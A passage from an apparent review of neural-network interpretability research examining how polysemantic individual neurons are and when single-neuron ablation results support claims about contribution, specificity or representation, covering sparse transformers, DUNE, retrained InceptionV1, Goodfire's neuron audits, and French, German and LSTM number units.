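Other designs limit which neurons connect to each other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. They looked for the smallest circuit within the model that could still do each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder method, which fixed a random pattern of connections before training, and also found that even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably.

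Gao and colleagues used ablation more than the earlier work on SoLU did. They set everything outside a circuit to its mean activation and checked that the model could still do the task. This is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient for that task, but it does not test specificity, because it does not measure what else the circuit's neurons do. Sparse connections should make a test of specificity easier to interpret, since a neuron that writes to few places can directly affect fewer computations.

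Herbst and colleagues' probes suggested that neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic, but the routing itself can make neurons look selective and ablations look specific. Suppose an expert receives 6% of tokens, and most of these are French. Ablating any neuron in that expert has no direct effect on the other 94%, so even a neuron unrelated to French will seem specific to it. A fair test would compare French with other text among the tokens the expert receives, and the chosen neuron with random neurons from the same expert.

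*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a different kind of ablation for these models, which zeroes all but the most active neurons on each token. This shows how many neurons a prediction needs, but not what any one of them represents.

### Splitting neurons after training

A further option is to leave training alone and split the finished neurons. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for image models by dividing a neuron into subunits whose activations always add up to the original. Their method assumes that if a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, different neurons in the previous layer cause the two responses. For each neuron, it works as follows:

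1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most.
2. For each region, multiply the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to this neuron. The products show what caused the response.
3. Group regions with similar causes, using a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
4. Create one subunit per group. If an incoming connection matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, give its weight to their subunits. Otherwise, divide the weight equally among all the subunits.

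Suppose a neuron that responds to dogs and violins is split into a dog subunit and a violin subunit. The original neuron receives input from three earlier neurons, each with a weight of 1. The first is active on dogs, the second on violins and the third on both. The dog subunit gets the first connection, the violin subunit gets the second, and each gets half of the third. If a dog picture activates the earlier neurons at 3, 0 and 1, the original neuron's input is 4, the dog subunit's is 3.5 and the violin subunit's is 0.5. The subunits' inputs add up exactly to the original neuron's, but the violin subunit still responds slightly to dogs.

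Because nothing is lost, the model's accuracy at classifying images stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, while most of the sparse autoencoders that Bağcı and colleagues tested reduced it by one to seven points. They measured monosemanticity in several ways, including how similar a unit's top images are. On this measure, the original neurons scored 36.2, the best autoencoder 56.9 and DUNE 64.9. They also adapted a test from Oikarinen and Weng, which measures how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation on all images, including those that activate it weakly. The original neurons scored 10.5, the best autoencoder 33.0 and DUNE 34.1. With SoLU, clean top examples were a poor guide to low activations, which makes this second result more important, but DUNE's lead over the autoencoders here is small.

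Bağcı and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring specificity. They used a model that writes captions for photographs and tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from its captions. They asked the model "Is there a cake in the image?", identified the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes", and suppressed them. They then checked whether the new caption omitted the cake and whether it kept the rest of the original. At several rates of successful removal, suppressing DUNE subunits preserved more of the rest of the caption than suppressing whole neurons or autoencoder units.

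This is better evidence than any rating of top examples, because it measures both the intended effect and the side effects. But the researchers suppressed several subunits at once rather than ablating single units, and they set each one to a negative multiple of its maximum activation rather than to zero. They also looked for side effects only in captions of photographs that contained the target, so they could have missed that a subunit also matters for photographs without cake.

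Splitting a neuron into subunits does not show that the concepts never shared it, because the rest of the network still receives only the sum of the subunits. If a dog and a violin each raise that sum to 4, later layers cannot distinguish the two from this neuron's output alone. Suppressing the violin subunit is more precise than ablating the whole neuron, but a claim about the original neuron still has to cover both concepts.

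### InceptionV1 retrained

The most optimistic result comes from retraining an image model, InceptionV1, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons interpretable. The original model dates from 2014 and was the standard subject of early interpretability research. One of its neurons is the famous example that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In October 2026, Cammarata reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that after retraining with these improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable.

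Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped popularise the original examples of polysemantic neurons, concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for them. Cammarata instead attributes them to the old architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions did not combine unrelated concepts, but they were broader. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds.

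The comparison with the early work reflects improvements in both the network and the tools. Researchers used to study such a neuron by generating an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible. 高 (2026) reports in a Chinese technology press article, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, that Cammarata found this procedure tended to drift towards cats and dogs, which are very common in the training data. Better tools made the original network look much more interpretable too. But the architecture must account for part of the difference, since Cammarata found that the original design still produced messy deep layers when retrained.

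高 describes a new reading of the cat-and-car neuron, in which it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, while round objects lower its activation. This reading makes the neuron monosemantic only if "V shape" counts as a feature, but an ablation could test the description. If the neuron represents V shapes, removing it should affect how the network handles flames as well as cats and cars, and should matter less for a car photographed from an angle where it looks round.

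Cammarata tested superposition more directly by reducing one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although they should have been badly mixed if a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together. They covered more than the original neurons did, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

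This result is weaker evidence against the theory of superposition than it seems. When features were almost always present, the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* dropped the less important ones instead of making them share neurons. Curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, so the theory predicts little sharing in an early visual layer. Inspecting only the ten remaining neurons would also not reveal any dropped features.

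Earlier work on the original network suggests the opposite. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in any individual neuron and that filled gaps in the angles the known detectors covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. According to 高, Cammarata suspects that such features are products of the autoencoder, and found that they responded more broadly than the original neurons.

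Ablation played some part in Cammarata's argument. 高 says it helped reinterpret a second classic example, in which the network seemed to store information about cars in a group of dog neurons. Tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit suggested that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. But that experiment concerned one circuit in the old network. The figure of 99% to 100% for the retrained network is the share of neurons that are easy to interpret, and it does not measure how specific the effects of ablating them would be.

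The class-by-class method of Zhou and colleagues would suit the retrained network well. A researcher could ablate each neuron in the last layer and record the change in accuracy on every class of image. They could judge polysemanticity better by whether the harmed classes fit the neuron's label than by how many there are, because a neuron for all cars should affect every class of car, while a neuron for sports cars should affect perhaps one. Some ablations may have no effect, because neurons for other kinds of car make up for the missing one.

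## How polysemantic neurons are in current language models

Cammarata's retrained network classifies images. In language models, the first estimates of how many neurons have a recognisable meaning were very low. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer Anthropic model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher rated a sample of the neurons, along with features from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and were higher when the rater had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the texts that activated a unit and the tokens it promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median autoencoder feature scored 12.

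This test was demanding because it covered each neuron's activations from zero to the maximum. Bricken and colleagues divided that range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them to avoid the bias of top examples. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues' raters, who saw only strong activations, had marked about 35% of ordinary neurons as interpretable. The models and scales also differed, but the choice of activations probably explains much of the gap.

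The other estimate from 2023 was automated. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. That number depends on the explainer model as well as the neurons. OpenAI reports, in an announcement with the same title, that larger explainer models got higher scores and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

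*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons by checking whether each neuron activates on all the strings that refer to the proposed concept and on no others, and whether it has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal role.

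*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. Across 100 million tokens, between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another copy, and these usually had clear interpretations. The share of neurons with a clear meaning could be higher than 5%, since some may exist in only one copy.

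### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata published a far more optimistic estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Results were roughly similar for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters.

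The jump from 1.7% to 90% in three years mostly reflects changes in researchers' methods and in what they count. The newer audits used much better tools and allowed a unit to have offshoots. They also counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons may still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, and zeroing the neuron removes both.

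Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Some apparently unrelated responses were also artefacts of the tool, which looked only at the text before a token. The *Titanic* neuron's extra firings often came just before the word "boat".

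Such corrections are reasonable, but someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any two things. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) They recommend testing any finding against explicit alternatives. For the 90% figure, one good control would be to merge the activating texts of two randomly chosen poles and count how often the same auditors report one main job with offshoots.

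As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model and trained an autoencoder on the result. It still produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the others. So at least in that case, they did not find patterns in everything they looked at.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If the neuron also fires on a word like "Riyadh", someone who saw only that word and "do it yourself" would think they had nothing in common.

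Two features can be linked by a chain of related steps without being related to each other. Whether a neuron that responds to both is polysemantic depends on whether one compares neighboring steps in the chain or only its two ends. If Cammarata is right, a researcher who ablates the neuron at least knows where to look for off-target effects, because they should occur on close relatives of the known feature. If features share neurons by accident or only because they rarely appear together, the off-target effects could occur on almost any feature.

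Cammarata presents this as an alternative to superposition. But even if superposition is rare, unrelated features may share neurons for other reasons, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Its inputs contain one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, so its loss is

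$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two features, whether or not the features are related. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that this removed superposition without making the neurons monosemantic.

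However, the example supports Cammarata if we change it so that A and B are followed by the same token. With a neuron that fires on both, the model predicts the next token perfectly half the time and guesses between two tokens the other half, for a loss of 0.35. A neuron that fires on A and C still gives a loss of 0.69. When some features have similar consequences, grouping them lowers the loss more, so training should tend to group them first. Unrelated features would then share a neuron mainly when no better grouping is available, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

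### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

In November, Cammarata's company published more detailed measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds, all made on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. In each layer, the router sends a token to experts with 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations on that token, zeroed the other 92.2%, and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons therefore contribute little to any particular prediction.

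A neuron could still have several unrelated jobs over a whole corpus. If the experiment keeps 7.8% of activations, it keeps the average neuron's activation on about one in 13 of the tokens that its expert receives, which is enough for several jobs. The increase in loss is also an average. If the intact model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% increase would be about 0.06 nats. The invented neuron for French and colour codes had an average effect of 0.005 nats, so the discarded activations could include the entire effects of about a dozen such neurons.

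Counting a neuron's modes is a more direct way to measure how many jobs it has. For a given firing of a neuron, Tigges and colleagues trace its subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They then cluster the subcircuits into modes, which are groups of firings with similar causes and uses. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that was causally far more important than the rest. The others had a small number of important modes.

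This approach has an advantage over reading the texts that activate a neuron, since two texts that look unrelated may trigger the same computation. But a mode that is causally unimportant on average may still matter a great deal on the few texts where it occurs. One neuron in the study has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. A researcher who tested it on text about American states would probably never see the second mode. The two modes may also be related, since Colorado has tornadoes and the words "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

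The third set of measurements tests short descriptions of neurons that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, it will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flags correctly.

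Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a description captures what the neuron does for the model. They ablated the neuron and inserted activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. If $L$ is the loss in each condition, and the ceiling is the most that such a replacement could achieve, the share of the damage that the description restores is

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

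The result for strong activations was 73% of the restorable damage, so the share of the total damage is lower. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 nats and the best possible replacement could restore 0.08 nats of that, 73% would be about 0.058 nats, or 58% of the total. Even so, this is a large advance on the explanations from 2023 that had little or no causal effect.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This test confirms that a description names something that activates the neuron, but it can't reveal what else does. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, an agent given the description "cats" could pass by writing about cats. The other two tests share this weakness to a lesser degree, because a description that omits a rare mode loses very little accuracy and undoes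 nearly as much damage on average. A single-neuron ablation is most likely to mislead when the neuron has such a mode.

### Whether strong activations carry most of the influence

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their effect through activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In the ResNet-50 image classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found that the 10% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 31% of its effect. The experiments differ in almost every respect, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. The table compares Oikarinen and Weng's test with the experiment in which Tigges and colleagues zeroed weak activations.

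| | Oikarinen and Weng | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Image classifier | Mixture-of-experts language model |
| What they ranked | Images, for one unit | Neurons, for one token |
| What they zeroed | One unit, on every image | All the weaker expert neurons at once |
| Measure | Sum of absolute changes in accuracy and loss | Increase in average loss |

The measure could explain much of the difference. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 on each of two strongly activating inputs, raises it by 0.01 on each of 49 others, and lowers it by 0.01 on each of another 49. The absolute changes add up to 1.58, of which the two strong inputs contribute 0.60, or 38%. But the small changes cancel in the average loss, so the two strong inputs account for its entire increase. Oikarinen and Weng's measure is better for finding every input that a neuron affects, while average loss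 is better for finding the inputs where the model benefits from the neuron.

"Weak" means different things in the two studies, because a neuron with an activation of 1 may be among the strongest in its layer on one token and among the weakest on the next. Oikarinen and Weng also ranked images by the average over a unit's whole activation map, so an image with a small dog in one corner could have a low average even though the unit responds strongly to the dog. Ablating the unit would then remove a strong local response from an image ranked as weakly activating.

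Language models may also differ from image models. The percentile result is more comparable with the image study than the zeroing experiment is, because it concerns how a neuron's influence varies over its own range. Tigges and colleagues found influence much more concentrated in strong activations than the image study did, and the choice of measure seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A neuron's top 20 texts are still too small a sample to label it from. The activations that matter most are those above the neuron's 97th percentile, and in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, that top 3% contains 300 million tokens. Even if the router sends the neuron's expert only one token in 30, about 10 million tokens would lie above that percentile.

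### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, examine polysemanticity through neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it seem to combine computer security with the New Testament, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

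The example also shows why the sign of a neuron's activation matters. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice the layer subtracts its output vector. Someone who looked up which tokens the vector promotes would therefore find the tokens that the neuron suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the model's later output. It averages this effect over many token positions and uses the result to translate a vector into a list of tokens. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

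The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some token positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits each group separately, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. A lens that missed weak second concepts would make neurons look less polysemantic than they are, but a noisy lens could also produce spurious second concepts, so the direction of the error is unclear.

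Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. The model usually gets a fact wrong only when many neurons are changed, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is much more hopeful than if each fact were scattered over unrelated neurons, though it depends on someone judging what counts as related. Because many neurons are involved, ablating one will seldom destroy a fact. A researcher who ablates a neuron that helps the model recall who wrote the fourth Gospel should expect it to still answer correctly, but with slightly less confidence.

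### Pooled and single-prompt ablation

If a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, polysemanticity should be much less of a problem when a researcher ablates it on a single prompt. On a prompt about the fourth Gospel, for example, the neuron adds "John", and ablating it removes that contribution. The neuron also fires on text about password crackers, but this doesn't affect the result because the prompt doesn't mention any. A pooled experiment averages the effect over many prompts, so it mixes the neuron's different contributions in proportions that depend on the dataset.

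Pooling can also hide an effect completely. In an invented example, the "John" neuron fires whenever someone asks who wrote one of the four Gospels. Ablating it raises the loss by 0.30 nats when the answer is John, and lowers it by 0.10 nats for each of Matthew, Mark and Luke, because the neuron was promoting the wrong name. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with the authorship of the Gospels, even though ablating it changes the loss on all four questions.

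This is a good argument for looking at individual prompts, but a long prompt can contain more than one of a neuron's features. If a neuron's second feature occurs at 1% of tokens, independently of the rest of the text, a prompt of 20 tokens contains it 18% of the time and a prompt of 500 tokens contains it more than 99% of the time. The real figures would be lower because features tend to cluster in particular documents. Still, someone who zeroes a neuron throughout a long prompt may be pooling the effects of different features without realising it. Ablating the neuron at a single token avoids this, and also separates the effects of positive and negative activations, because an activation can have only one sign at a time.

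Researchers also don't choose neurons at random. They usually ablate the ones with the largest effects or the most striking activations, and the rate of double contributions among those neurons could be well above or below 1%. Shone and Dunlap's figure covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, so a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions. For example, its two poles add opposite vectors, which may promote unrelated tokens.

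The argument also assumes that an output vector has a stable meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt trained a steering vector, a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It made the model do a different task at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced their own task when added alone, but a third, unrelated task when added together.

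By analogy, a neuron might have a different effect when it adds a small amount of its output vector than when it adds a large amount, and the effect could depend on what other neurons are adding at the same token. If so, the result of ablating a neuron on one prompt might not hold on another, even if the neuron contributes the same vector on both. But Hewitt trained these vectors to have this property, and ordinary neurons may well behave more simply. Shone and Dunlap found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across layers, which suggests that ordinary neurons often do, although moving an output to another layer is not the same as changing its strength.

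Even a clean ablation result on one prompt supports only a narrow claim, because the ablation doesn't compare that prompt with others. On the prompt about the fourth Gospel, the result would look the same whether the neuron promoted biblical names or men's names in general. To tell these apart, the researcher needs other prompts and must again choose which ones to compare.

Ablating a neuron on a single prompt therefore avoids most of the mixing between its functions, but it doesn't support the general claim about the neuron that researchers usually want to make. It is much easier to show that a neuron helped produce "John" on one prompt than to show that it is "the John neuron". A compromise is to ablate the neuron on many prompts and keep the results separate, which preserves the information that would be lost by pooling them.

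### Larger models and the router

In the most systematic reply to the Goodfire papers, inneratom-ai tested whether neurons remain sparse in other models. It set the 2.9% increase in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell, for example from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number they needed rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models.

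| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The two trends are compatible because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. inneratom-ai also notes that the original experiment left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that Tigges and colleagues kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If one instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the budget.

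These numbers weaken the claim that large models are sparse in a way that makes them easy to interpret. Explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model neuron by neuron would require 286,000 descriptions, even if every description were perfect. The numbers also suggest that the typical neuron accounts for a smaller part of each prediction in a larger model, so the effects of single-neuron ablations may become harder to detect as models grow. However, they are not evidence that the neurons are polysemantic, since a larger model may use more neurons to represent more things.

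An expert neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends to it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This somewhat supports the worry that Herbst and colleagues' probes overstated how clean expert neurons are.

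It is less clear whether the same is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. In that model, a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, and inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the test there. Cammarata's 90% figure comes from a dense model, which has no router, so this objection does not apply. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure separately with a labelling study.

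### Which texts the estimates cover

Every one of these estimates also depends on the text that the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The post lists kinds of text that deserve a separate test:

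- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

The post reports no experiments, so it can't show that neurons are less clean on such text, but it identifies a serious gap for anyone interpreting an ablation. A neuron with one main role on ordinary web text might have another on jailbreaks, and if jailbreaks are very rare in the corpus, the second role will hardly affect a prevalence estimate. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than the corpus does can test a description beyond familiar text, but only in the direction the description already suggests.

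Some evidence suggests that neuron labels are useful on text that matters for safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors also steered models about as well as vectors trained for steering. A label can pass both tests and still omit the neuron's other functions, because a useful detector only has to respond more to harmful text than to the rest of the test set.

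## When a single-neuron claim is defensible

Many single-neuron claims go wrong because the researcher has evidence for a modest claim and states a stronger one. For a neuron that seems to respond to French, there are three claims to separate:

- Contribution: on this passage, the neuron helped the model predict the next token.
- Specificity: on this collection of texts, removing the neuron harms predictions on French and changes little else.
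- Representation: the neuron represents French and nothing else.

A contribution claim needs little more than one ablation. The researcher should repeat the ablation with a second replacement value, in case the first value itself caused the damage, and compare the effect with that of ablating other neurons that were about as active on the passage. The neuron doesn't have to be monosemantic, because one that also responds to colour codes can still have helped with French.

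A specificity claim needs many French passages, many other kinds of text, and a separate result for each kind. It also has to name the collection, because the balance of a neuron's effects changes with the corpus. If $e_c$ is the average rise in loss on context $c$, a strict measure compares French with the worst-affected other context:

$$\text{margin} = e_{\text{French}} - \max_{c \neq \text{French}} e_c$$

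Averaging over the other contexts could hide serious harm to one of them. The strict measure is more sensitive to noise, so each context needs a reasonable amount of text.

A representation claim, such as "this neuron represents French and nothing else", covers every text the model could receive, so no finite set of tests can establish it. It also depends on what counts as one feature. Evidence can make the claim more plausible, but a researcher is usually better off making a bounded claim, such as "in 300 million tokens of web text, we found nothing except French that strongly activated this neuron".

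### The French neuron and the German neuron

Gurnee and colleagues have some of the best evidence for a specificity claim. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In the largest model they studied, which has about 524,000, zeroing one neuron raised that loss by only 0.2%. Loss in other contexts barely changed.

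The effect is most likely smaller in the larger model because it has many more neurons with information about French. The smaller effect also makes specificity harder to show. If the ablation raised the loss on some other kind of text by 0.1%, the effect on French would still be 80 times as large in the small model, but only twice as large in the large model. A researcher working on a large model therefore has to measure off-target effects far more precisely.

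Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic, but they do not call this proved. One difficulty is deciding what counts as "French". The neuron also fires outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. It may represent something broader than the language, or it may represent the language and make understandable errors. Similarly, many of their neurons for programming languages do not fire inside code comments, which are part of the program but are usually written in English.

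Rare features are a more serious difficulty. A feature that drives the neuron once in ten million tokens will rarely appear in a random sample and won't noticeably change an average. There is reason to expect such features, since almost any common feature has rare ones that never occur alongside it and could share its neuron with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that someone would have to examine the neuron's strongest activations by hand in kinds of text that should contain little French.

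In a follow-up study, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) examined a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. They replaced its activation with its average on English text, which raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. This replacement suits the purpose because it gives the neuron the value it would normally have if the text were English.

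They looked for other neurons that can tell German from English and found 229 that did so with an F1 score above 0.85 at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language when ablated. This is less surprising given that many of them were good detectors only briefly, early in training. Even so, someone who picked a neuron from this list for its probe score would probably have picked one that hardly affected the loss when ablated.

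The main German neuron shows the same gap between how well a neuron detects a feature and how much the model depends on it. Quirke and colleagues studied checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The neuron already had an F1 score of 0.9 for detecting German by checkpoint 13 and remained a good detector throughout, but the rest of the model came to depend on it gradually. Ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

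To find out what the model used the neuron for, they split its effect in two. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron while holding every later layer at its activations from the intact model, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the final logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and gave the later layers the activations they had after the ablation. Both effects were large. The neuron directly promotes common German tokens and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. Its indirect effect comes through neurons in later layers, which recognise and continue common German phrases only when the German neuron is active.

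Ablating the neuron more than doubled the fully trained model's loss on a set of three-token German sequences chosen because the neuron mattered for them. Yet early in training, the model predicted the same sequences almost as well without relying on the neuron. So the ablation shows that the trained model depends on the neuron for these sequences, but not that a model needs such a neuron to predict them.

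The test text came from proceedings of the European Parliament, so this evidence supports a specificity claim only about German and English in those proceedings. It doesn't show what the neuron does in Dutch or in Java code. The label "German neuron" is reasonable shorthand, but "a neuron that promotes German tokens and enables German phrase detectors" would be more informative, and a researcher could test each part separately.

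### Number units in a recurrent network

Specificity is easier to demonstrate when the comparison texts differ in only one respect. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units in two layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which learned gates control what is stored, kept and output. Its hidden units are part of the network's running state, unlike MLP neurons.

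The network had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer "cars". Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each unit in turn and measured how often the network preferred the correct form, and two units stood out. The table gives the percentage accuracy for four versions of this sentence, with 600 examples of each.

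| Subject | Noun in between | Intact | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | Fell by less than 10 | 54.2 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | Fell by less than 10 | Fell by less than 10 |

Zeroing unit 776 did serious damage only with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 did so only with singular ones. General disruption would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because even if it pushed the network towards the more common verb form, both ablations would harm the same kind of sentence.

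Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lakretz and colleagues found that each unit's output weights had opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, whereas two arbitrary units showed no such division. They also found that each unit stores the number of the subject, closes its input to most of what follows, and holds the value until the verb. Another unit, which tracks whether the sentence is still between its subject and its verb, has unusually strong connections to the gates that control these steps. The main findings recurred in copies of the network trained from different random starting weights and with different settings.

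Unit 776 is better described as carrying the number of a plural subject past an intervening noun than as "the plural unit". When the verb came straight after the subject, zeroing unit 776 or its singular counterpart did little harm, because other units also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten such units, which track the number of the most recent noun rather than the subject. Ablating all ten together significantly reduced accuracy on sentences with no words between subject and verb, compared with ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size.

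The choice of sentences mattered a great deal. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. A researcher who had used only that collection might have missed unit 988, the singular unit. Every test concerned agreement, so the results support a strong claim about specificity within agreement but don't show whether either unit also affects pronouns, say, or something unrelated to grammar.

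### Knowledge neurons

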